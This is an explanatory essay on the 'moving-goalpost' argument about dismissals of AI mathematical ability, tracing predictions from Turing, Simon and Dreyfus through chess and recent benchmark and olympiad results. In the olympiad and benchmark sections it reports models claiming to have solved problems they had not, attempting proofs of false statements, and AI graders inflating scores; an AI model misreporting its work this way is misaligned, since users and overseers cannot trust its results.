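# Will Future AI Progress Make Current Dismissals of AI Mathematical Ability Obsolete? The Moving-Goalpost Argument

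## What is the moving-goalpost argument?

By December 2026, AI systems had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, and the dispute had moved from whether machines can solve such problems to what their success shows. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They granted that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but said that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars in 2000 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reported that the institute had not decided by early December whether to pay. The institute's president said that the prize rules date from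 a pre-AI era.

People who make the moving-goalpost argument hold that skeptics named one milestone after another that machines could not reach, that machines reached each of them, and that machines will also reach whatever skeptics name today. A dismissal here is any statement that AI lacks, will not soon gain or can never have some mathematical ability, or that the ability does not matter. A speaker's criterion is the achievement or property that the speaker says would show real ability. Moving the goalposts means replacing a criterion after machines have met it, with no reason for the change other than that they met it.

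### The ladder of mathematical tasks

Most of the milestones can be roughly ordered by how much the person who sets the task already knows.

School word problems are at the bottom. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 such problems, most of which take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must work out how many each person gets (six). GSM8K is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which researchers score AI systems. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. GSM8K reached that point with GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that scored 92%, according to Skuse in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*.

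Competition problems need an idea as well as care. Skuse gives an example from MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school contests: find every p such that, for all positive q, the fraction 3(pq² + p²q + 3q² + 3pq)/(p + q) is greater than 2p²q. The idea is to notice that the numerator factors into 3q(p + q)(p + 3). The p + q cancels, and q cancels from both sides, leaving 2p² − 3p − 9 < 0, which holds for p between −3/2 and 3. Negative values of p are excluded because the denominator would be zero at q = −p, so the answer is every p from 0 up to but not including 3. The highest level of this kind of mathematics is the International Mathematical Olympiad, which gives contestants six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours and asks for complete arguments. Even there, the examiners already have the solutions, and *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine,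 2026) gave this as the reason good olympiad results did not have to mean progress in research.

The next level is research problems with known answers. First Proof, which eleven mathematicians put together in early 2026, consists of ten questions from their own work. Skuse compares their difficulty to that of lemmas, the intermediate results used in a larger proof. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that the group had shared with nobody, so no AI could have read it beforehand. The best-known benchmark at this level is FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes several hundred unpublished problems in four tiers, from undergraduate exercises to research mathematics. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the top tier, so this benchmark is also saturated.

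Open problems have no answer key. The unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed that a known arrangement was essentially the best possible and tried to prove it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model showed that they were wrong, using ideas from algebraic number theory, whose experts had no particular reason to look at the question, as Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) explains. Open problems differ enormously in difficulty, so "AI cannot solve open problems" is a much vaguer criterion than it sounds. Erdős alone left more than 1,200 problems, of which Skuse counted 692 still open in spring 2026, and some are open mainly because few people have tried them.

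When nobody knows the answer to a problem, only a proof can show that a proposed answer is correct. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) cites David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows logically from earlier ones. Mathematicians rarely write out every step, but they can do so in the programming language Lean, and a computer then checks each one. The computer checks only the logic, so people still have to make sure that the theorem in the code is the one they meant. The Lean and Mathlib communities treated this as a separate task when they certified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and used two independent tools to compare the code's theorem with the standard statement (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

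The top rung of the ladder is building new theories, where mathematicians must also come up with the question. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, calls this "idea-generating", as opposed to "puzzle-solving", and gives Hardy spaces and Banach lattices as examples of concepts that somebody once thought worth defining. It is easy to define something that may interest nobody, which Goedecke illustrates with a made-up "Goedecke set", the natural numbers whose digits add up to a prime. Finding out whether a concept is fruitful can take years or decades, so a claim that AI has or has not reached this rung is hard to settle quickly. *The Month AI Conquered Math*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics".

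### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Later AI systems overtook past dismissals of AI's mathematical ability.
2. Today's dismissals resemble the ones that failed.
3. The causes of the progress that overtook the earlier dismissals are still at work.
4. So later systems will overtake today's dismissals too.

The mathematician Daniel Litt comes close to the first and third premises in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026). Litt wrote that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers, that one year earlier they had reached a gold-medal score at the olympiad, and that they were now resolving major open questions on their own. Litt found it hard to imagine the trend lasting another year but expected that it would. AI "arguably" still does worse than people at building theories, asking questions and writing mathematics up, but Litt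 thinks it would be unwise for universities to respond by rewarding those skills, because models improve faster than universities adapt.

The second premise is the easiest to overlook. "AI cannot add reliably" and "AI cannot build a theory" sound alike, but they are comparable in the relevant sense only if whatever got machines past the first obstacle also works on the second. One difference is that a computer can instantly check whether a sum is right. The argument is an inference from past to future, not a deductive proof, so it is only as strong as the similarity between the cases.

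### A claim about skeptics and a claim about machines

The argument usually combines two claims. The first is that skeptics change their criteria whenever machines meet them, and the second is that machines will meet the next criterion as well.

Scientific American published a popular version of the first claim in November 2025, in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. A friend of the writer argued that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, and that the goalposts shift each time AI improves. The article's standard example is chess, which had been treated as a proxy for thinking but mattered much less to discussions of intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some of these changes may be fair. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* compares them to the false summits climbers meet, where reaching what looked like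 the top reveals higher ground behind it.

Even if every skeptic had been changing criteria in bad faith for thirty years, the criterion they hold now could still be one that no machine will ever meet. Their motives for choosing it don't affect what machines can do.

The prediction that AI progress will make current dismissals obsolete can also be right when nobody has moved the goalposts. Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, wrote in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that she had not predicted that AI would solve major mathematical problems, and had not believed that it did until she saw it for herself at the end of July 2026. She now calls its power in mathematics "undeniable". The August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security observed that no AI had yet met its criterion of developing a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, but guessed that one would manage this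 kind of creativity "sooner rather than later".

The two claims need different evidence. Showing that somebody moved the goalposts requires dated statements from the same person, before and after AI reached the milestone. A list of criteria from "the skeptics" that AI has since met is not enough. If one person named chess in 1990 and a different person named the olympiad in 2020, the list looks like a retreat even though neither person changed their criterion. The claim about the future requires evidence about machines, and what skeptics said is at most a guide to where to look for it.

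### Four kinds of dismissal

A claim like "AI cannot do research mathematics" can mean at least four things, and the evidence that would refute it depends on which one the speaker meant. The one-line examples below are invented.

A dismissal may be a report on present systems, such as "The best model of 2024 gets most of these problems wrong." To refute this, one must show that it was false of that model at that time, perhaps because the testers marked right answers wrong or the problems were faulty. In May 2026, for example, Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. The performance of a 2026 model cannot refute a true report on a 2024 model. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2021 that even the largest language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce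 more of it) did poorly on school word problems. That is still true of those models, though it is now a historical finding. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) dated his assessment in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* to early August and addressed readers in "the distant future (a month from now, say)", expecting it to survive mainly as a record.

A dated forecast, such as "No AI will prove a theorem worth publishing before 2030," is riskier. One such theorem in 2029 would refute it, and nothing can fully vindicate it until the date has passed. The outcome depends heavily on what counts as "worth publishing", so careful forecasters write down in advance the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, called resolution criteria. A forecast's conditions matter as well. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their own results and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters,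 the adjustable numbers inside it, to solve 80% of their problems. This is some 57,000 times as many as the largest model they tested had. They called the extrapolation naive, tied it to one training method, and used it to argue for finding a better method, so it would be misleading to quote it today simply as a bad prediction.

Claims of impossibility have no time limit. Consider an invented example: "No language model will ever prove anything that its training data did not already contain." A single genuine counterexample would refute this claim, while no number of failures could establish it. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI recalling that a year earlier people thought there might be "some fundamental obstruction" of this sort. The weak point in the invented example is the word "contain". If every new combination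 of known ideas counts as already contained in the data, the claim can't be refuted, but by that standard a great many human proofs contain nothing new either. The claim also covers only language models, so a proof by a machine of some other design would not refute it.

Last, the speaker may be making a value judgment, such as "A proof that nobody understands is not worth having." No achievement by a machine can refute this, so an opponent has to argue about what mathematics is for. Such judgments are older than the recent results. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), an essay from April, before the unit distance result, opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

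But judgments of value often rest on facts, which can change. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objected that the proof did not advance understanding as earlier human work had. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he writes will probably take years. If they succeed, it will no longer be true that nobody understands the proof, but that won't refute the belief that understanding is what counts. The association also wrote that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that the proof was correct. This described the situation at the time, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof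 after running it through several independent checkers.

Speakers and their critics both shift from one kind of claim to another. A critic who presents a true report from 2024 as a failed prediction wrongly adds it to the list of dismissals that AI progress has disproved. A skeptic can just as easily misrepresent an earlier "never" as having meant only "not yet".

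## Where did the argument come from?

Since the first years of the digital computer, people have said that machines will never do some particular thing, and others have replied that such claims are unsupported. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) reviewed objections to thinking machines and named one group "Arguments from Various Disabilities", which take the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X included having a sense of humour, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new.

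Turing remarked that people usually offered no support for these statements, and he thought they came from scientific induction. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. Each does one narrow job and is useless for a slightly different one, so the person concludes that all machines must be like this. Turing thought the sample was far too small, and compared the reasoning to that of most English children, who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

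Turing also had a reason to expect that later machines would be different. Many of the limits people had noticed came from a lack of storage, and until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare. This reason matters more than his point about small samples, which shows only that a "never" based on a few old machines lacks support. Showing that it is probably false requires finding what held those machines back and showing that it is changing. His warning about small samples also applies to anyone who infers from a handful of failed dismissals that the next one will fail.

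One objection on Turing's list was based on theorems instead of experience. Kurt Gödel, Turing and others had proved that any given digital computer will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or never answer them. One such question is whether a certain other machine, described in full, will ever answer "Yes" to anything. Some people took this as proof of a disability that human minds don't share. Turing replied that nobody had shown human minds to be free of such limits, and that another machine might answer the question the first could not. No future computer can refute the theorems, but they don't identify any mathematics that people can do and machines cannot.

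### The AI effect

Turing also noticed that explaining how a machine could do X made little impression in these conversations, because listeners thought the method, being mechanical, was "really rather base". This is an early description of what people now call the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. The best-known account is in *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck's history of the field. In a passage that Daring Fireball (2016) quotes, she wrote that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied, "That's not thinking".

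The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the same complaint in a line usually quoted as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". In his *CV*, Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 and corrects it to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His wording is about the concept of intelligence, whereas the popular version is about a research field, where people normally move on to unsolved problems. Tesler was describing people who define humanity partly by an intelligence that nothing else has, and who must therefore find another name for whatever a machine or an animal can do. Turing had suspected the same motive in 1950 and thought it was probably strongest in intellectual people, because they value thinking most.

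Some critics never accepted performance as a criterion for thinking, so McCorduck's chorus does not show that any one critic moved the goalposts. *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in The American Scholar, starts from Ada Lovelace's 1842 remark that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It argues that each new feat shows our progress in finding algorithms, while the computer does only what it always did. A critic with this view can say "That's not thinking" after every success without being inconsistent.

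The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter commented both before and after the event. His 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* helped spread Tesler's saying. In it, he also asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered "No." He expected any program that strong to have general intelligence, and thought it might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He presented this as a personal opinion that might change.

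Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, called the prediction "thoroughly disproved". He was writing after Kasparov, then world champion, had won a first match against Deep Blue. Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone, yet it could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. (It won't, since bishops move diagonally.)

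In October 1997, months after Deep Blue had won the rematch, Hofstadter had not yet dismissed chess. He was organising public symposia on whether computers were approaching human-level creativity, and chess and go were among the areas he found most interesting, according to Stanford University's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*. By 2013 he was asking "so what?" about Deep Blue, because its play revealed nothing about how people play. The quotation is from a profile by James Somers, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*.

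In 1979, Hofstadter thought that unbeatable chess would come only with general intelligence. Deep Blue showed this to be false, and anyone who learns that has to stop treating chess as evidence of general intelligence. Hofstadter therefore had a good reason to change his criterion, although dropping chess after a machine had mastered it looks like moving the goalposts. His interest in how people think was also much older than the match. The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013) recounts from the same profile that this interest was why he had drifted away from mainstream AI, where researchers wanted machines to perform by any means available. He later changed his mind about AI much more broadly, saying in a 2023 interview that recent systems had overturned some of his core beliefs and that he found them terrifying.

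### Ten years to a chess champion

Enthusiasts have an equally long record of being wrong. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a speech to the Operations Research Society of America. He had written it with Allen Newell, a fellow founder of AI, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" and would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". He also predicted that a computer would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. He said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

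Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints much of the speech, including its evidence. Simon's main example was a program that he, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written to find proofs in logic. It used heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search when no practical procedure is sure to succeed. Simon admitted that successful programs of this sort were "still very few". The program proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook, but all of them were already known. Expecting a program to prove an important new theorem within ten years was therefore a very long extrapolation.

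The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked these forecasts two years before their deadline. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reported that no chess program could "play even amateur chess", and that the one by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved geometry theorems, had forecast in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but this had not happened. Dreyfus saw a pattern of early success on easy tasks followed by unexpected difficulty. He also accused the enthusiasts of choosing a convenient criterion. Two of them had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus wrote that by this standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon.

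Dreyfus thought chess was hard for computers because it has too many possible moves to check. A position offers about 30 legal moves, so a program that looks six moves ahead has to consider 30⁶ sequences, or 729 million. In checkers, with about seven moves per position, the figure is under 118,000. A chess program must therefore ignore most sequences, and Dreyfus argued that no rules could safely tell it which ones. Human players first "zero in" on a promising part of the board, guided by things at the edge of their awareness, and only then count out moves. He thought digital computers could not zero in this way. He put chess in the same class as proving theorems in areas of mathematics where no procedure can settle every question. He wrote that this class was open to computers "to only a small extent" and concluded that the boundary of what they could do "is near".

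Not long afterwards, Dreyfus lost to MacHack VI, a chess program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) happily recounts arranging the game. A computing newsletter printed the moves with Dreyfus's phrase about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus objected that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction.

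This is a fair defence of that one sentence if the fact was right, but it may not have been. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* describes an earlier MIT program that could beat amateurs by 1962. The defence also does not cover Dreyfus's forecast that "the boundary is near", which Papert challenged with a dilemma. Dreyfus had said that there would be no "significant" developments without a new kind of computer. If Greenblatt's program was not significant because it was not a world champion, Dreyfus was denying machines only superhuman ability, which most researchers were not promising. If it was significant, his way of locating the boundary had failed. Papert also asked why anyone would draw conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade without considering what a million times the capacity might do.

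Later writers have exaggerated Dreyfus's error. He reported that a child had beaten one particular program, but a post on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology, says he believed a computer could not beat even a child.

### How late the predictions were

Simon and Newell's ten-year deadline for a computer to become world chess champion passed in November 1967. MacHack VI was then playing respectable tournament chess but was far from championship level. Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that David Levy, an International Master, bet around that time that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won the bet in 1978. In 1984, a panel of experts still disagreed about whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, 29 and a half years after the deadline.

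The theorem is harder to date. The usual candidate is the solution of the Robbins problem, which concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three rules are enough to define it. Two of them say that order and grouping make no difference to "or", written +. With n for "not", the third is

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Herbert Robbins asked whether a slightly simpler equation could replace the third rule:

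n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Every Boolean algebra obeys this equation, since the left side amounts to "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which is just x. The hard part was showing that nothing else obeys it together with the first two rules. The logician Alfred Tarski worked on the question and gave it to students and visitors, according to *breakthrough in AI*, a mailing-list post from 1996. On 2 October that year, William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave the problem to EQP, a program he had written, and eight days later it produced a proof. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes the proof as automatic, but *Robbins Algebra* (Veroff, 2002) explains that EQP proved a condition that people had already shown to be sufficient.

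If this was the important new theorem, the prediction came true almost 29 years late. The theorem's importance is debatable. The mailing-list post places the problem on the fringe between mathematics and logic, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* mentions a few theoretical applications and no practical ones. It also notes that computers had found difficult proofs of conjectures before, so by a generous standard the prediction could have come true earlier. The four-colour theorem of 1976 is a poor candidate because people devised the argument and used a computer to check cases. Under a strict standard, Simon and Newell's prediction might not have come true until the unit distance result of May 2026, more than 58 years late.

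Simon and Newell were right that machines would do both things, but it took about forty years instead of ten. Dreyfus correctly doubted that it would happen by 1967, but he was wrong that digital computers were close to their limit. Other researchers were more cautious by the early 1970s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a poll of 67 computer scientists from about 1972, in which 1% expected adult human-level intelligence in ten years and 25% expected it to take more than fifty.

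### What chess taught each side

Enthusiasts saw Deep Blue's victory as a refutation of Dreyfus's dismissal of computer chess. Dreyfus had reasoned from how people play chess to what a computer would need, but Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions, without anything like a grandmaster's sense of the board. Papert had warned in 1968 that we cannot infer how a machine must work from our impression of how our own minds get the same result.

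Skeptics learned that winning at chess had been a poor sign of general intelligence. Davis had said so before Deep Blue won. He thought Kasparov won the first match by stepping back from the game to find and exploit Deep Blue's weaknesses. Davis allowed that the next program might win anyway, but held that a reasoner who could abstract in this way would still have far greater creative and adaptive powers. He therefore did not invent this criterion after the defeat. Enthusiasts needed the lesson too, since Simon had presented a chess champion as one step in a rapid advance toward the whole range of human problems. The champion arrived thirty years later than he had predicted and could only play chess.

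Moravec's paradox helps explain why both sides had expected more. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get adult-level performance from computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that natural selection had refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to us, while abstract thought is recent and feels hard because we are not yet good at it. People who play chess well can also recognise a face and cross a room, so people took the rare skill as the mark of intelligence and ignored the common ones, but a machine can have the rare skill without the others.

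The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox predicts which tasks will be hard for AI, and thinks it mostly describes which tasks researchers find worth working on. Even if he is right, the point about chess still holds, because it depends only on the fact that a machine can have one skill without the others that usually accompany it in people.

The Fields medallists who called problem-solving a "proxy" for understanding in 2026 were reasoning about mathematics much as Hofstadter had reasoned about chess. The comparison is imperfect because mathematicians can build on a proven theorem, whatever kind of machine proved it, whereas a won chess game has no further use.

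## What was said about AI on tests and competitions, and what happened?

Simon and Newell's predictions came true decades late. Since 2021, people have mostly made the opposite error about mathematics tests, and AI systems have done within months or a few years what was thought to be far off. This is easiest to check on tests because the answers are already known, and both the scores and the statements about them are dated.

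### School problems and contest answers

Language models did poorly on GSM8K's school word problems when the benchmark came out in October 2021, and GPT-4 scored 92% on them in March 2023. Skuse puts the gap at just over two years, but the GSM8K and GPT-4 papers came out 17 months apart.

Models took longer to score highly on MATH, the collection of high-school contest problems. When it was released in 2021, the best models scored about 5%, while Skuse puts an average computer science PhD student at around 40%. OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% in 2024. The low 2021 scores on both benchmarks were accurate results rather than forecasts, so they are weak examples of failed dismissals.

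Contests that ask only for a final answer no longer separate the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) comes from the group behind MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests and research questions. It reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 97% on both of the American high-school contests it used. The group had also compiled Apex, a set of 12 contest problems that none of the models it tried in August 2025 could solve. By May 2026 the best score on Apex was 80%.

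A model may score high on an old public test because its training data included the test problems or their answers, which is called contamination. It may also have trained on so many similar problems that it could answer by relying on the resemblance. One way to check is to change the questions slightly.

### Familiar questions with small changes

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues did this in *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024). They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers could vary while the solution steps stayed the same. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

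They also made some questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The longest version adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10.

For a final set of problems, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

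Changing the names in the questions had little effect on scores, and changing the numbers had somewhat more. Making the questions longer and adding irrelevant clauses lowered scores the most, especially for small models. The table gives the percentage of right answers for three of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
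| Gemma2-9B (Google, small) | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that scores dropped because "current LLMs [large language models] are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. They doubted there was an easy fix. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same question before a version with an irrelevant clause did not prevent the drop in most of the stronger models they tested. Training a small model on questions with one extra clause made it slightly better at those and worse at questions with two. They took this as a sign that more training data would not improve reasoning.

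The drops were real for the models Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, though the drop from changing the names and numbers in the original questions may not be statistically significant. They concede that it isn't under the assumptions of a different test, which other researchers have argued for. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered scores far too much for the choice of test to matter.

Their explanation was less well supported, and one of their own results counted against it. If models only matched patterns, longer questions should have lowered every model's score, yet o1-preview did as well with two extra clauses as with none. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had trained o1 differently, using reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) to improve its chains of reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that o1-preview was much stronger, but they grouped it with the rest because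 it was still misled by irrelevant clauses. In one question, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 at today's prices, and an added detail is that prices were 10% lower last year. The model subtracted the 10% and answered $261.90.

They had defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. Nine months later, in July 2025, language models wrote proofs for five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone can still deny that this was reasoning, but only by holding that what happens inside the model matters and that the proofs are poor evidence of it. The olympiad does not refute the statement about "current" models, which was not a forecast, but it does count against the broader conclusion many readers would draw, that language models are inherently unable to get past this point.

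The weakness that the kiwi problem revealed lasted longer. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a harder test of the same sort, in which models were asked to prove statements from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers that had been altered to make them false. A model passed if it noticed the falsehood or admitted that it had no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. In spring 2026, most leading models still tended to accept whatever a question told them, even though they could solve far harder problems than those in GSM8K. The 34-point difference between two successive OpenAI models suggests that this weakness won't be permanent either.

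### Proofs at the olympiads

A model can also reach a correct final answer through a bad argument. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models for complete proofs. They used the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and began testing within hours of the problems' release, before any model could have trained on them. Each model tried every problem four times. The four judges had all been on a national olympiad team or in the final selection for one. Two of them marked each solution, using a scheme they had drawn up in advance. Each problem was worth seven points, so a perfect total was 42.

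Of the 11 models in the current version of the study, seven scored 2 points or fewer, or under 5%. Only one of those seven models' 168 solutions earned full marks. A version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the contest had the highest score, 12.6 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3. The top four models got most of their points from the two easiest problems.

The judges also recorded that the models skipped crucial steps as "trivial", assumed that a pattern in small cases would always hold, and often tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts. Unlike human contestants, who usually know when they are stuck, the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Some errors came from training that rewards a clearly marked final answer. A model called QwQ, for example, correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the condition in one problem, but gave its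 answer as 2.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that language models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning" and that existing training methods might not be enough. The first claim fairly described the models they had tested, but "far" also suggests a long wait. In July 2025, four months after the study appeared, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

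A year earlier, two Google DeepMind systems had solved four problems between them, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the questions into formal language, and three of the solutions took up to three days. The 2025 models read the questions in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limits. The problem they missed was the hardest of the six by Epoch AI's ratings.

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, collected the objections in an August 2025 Scientific American article, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. She pointed out that publicly available models had done much worse. In a parallel test by MathArena, five of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, produced no completely correct solutions. Petrov and colleagues' report was therefore still true of the models most people could use.

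Several objections concerned how the companies ran their tests. Models often write many solutions and submit the one they judge best, which Riehl compared to students working separately and handing in only the best paper. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, said the organisation could not validate the methods, including how much computing power the models had used and whether people had helped. These were reasonable doubts about results announced by the companies that built the models.

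Independent tests have since answered most of these objections. MathArena's researchers ran the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and checked every grade by hand. GPT-5.4 scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 98%. The official jury for the December 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, gave 86% to a system built on a DeepSeek model, which would have put it among the top three human participants. The objection about choosing between many attempts still partly applies to systems that do this, but it doesn't explain a rise in scores from 30% or less to 98% in a little over a year.

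The starting score is uncertain. *Beyond Benchmarks* says that the best model released before the 2025 contest scored just under 5%. Petrov and colleagues, from the same group, count Gemini 2.5 Pro as available before the problems became public, which puts the starting score at about 25%.

Models also became better at grading. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues found that some AI graders inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. A year later, GPT-5.4 graded three leading models to within a point of the human-checked scores, though Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 still graded too high.

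Riehl's other objections did not depend on the score. Riehl argued that olympiad questions are unlike research, and quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had arrived at Cambridge with an olympiad gold medal and been "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". A score of 98 per cent on another olympiad does not answer this objection. Riehl also wrote "I'll never trust an LLM" to provide a proof that Riehl could not personally verify. This is a rule about when to believe a proof, not a prediction about what machines will do. Riehl would accept proofs that a program such as Lean had checked, and the start-up Harmonic had already posted such proofs for five of the 2025 problems.

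### FrontierMath

By late 2024 the best models scored over 90% on both GSM8K and MATH, and Epoch AI wanted a test that would stay difficult for longer. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced one on 8 November. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed unpublished problems that would typically take a specialist hours or days. The answers were large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess had less than a 1% chance of being right. Six leading models had plenty of time and could run code, but none solved more than 2% of the problems.

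Mathematicians who saw the hardest problems did not expect AI to solve them soon. Terence Tao thought that, without a real expert in the area, the only way to solve them in the near term would be to pair someone like a graduate student with AI and algebra software. He predicted that they would "resist AIs for several years" (quoted in Wolf, 2025). Timothy Gowers said that the ones he had looked at seemed to be at "a different level of difficulty from IMO problems". On Lean Zulip (2024), a forum for Lean users, one person compared an AI with a very high score to one that could beat the top humans at Go.

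When Epoch AI interviewed Tao, Gowers, Richard Borcherds and the olympiad expert Evan Chen, all four agreed that machines could in principle automate mathematical research completely, so they were not dismissing AI in general. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at mathematical research in "about ten years or so". He gave little weight to claims that AI would never really understand mathematics, because he had heard strong chess players say the same about computers and chess.

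Scores on the first three tiers soon rose. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the problems by April 2025. In October the best single run, by GPT-5, reached 29%. This was three months after the olympiad gold medals, so it fits Gowers's comparison, although different models won the medals.

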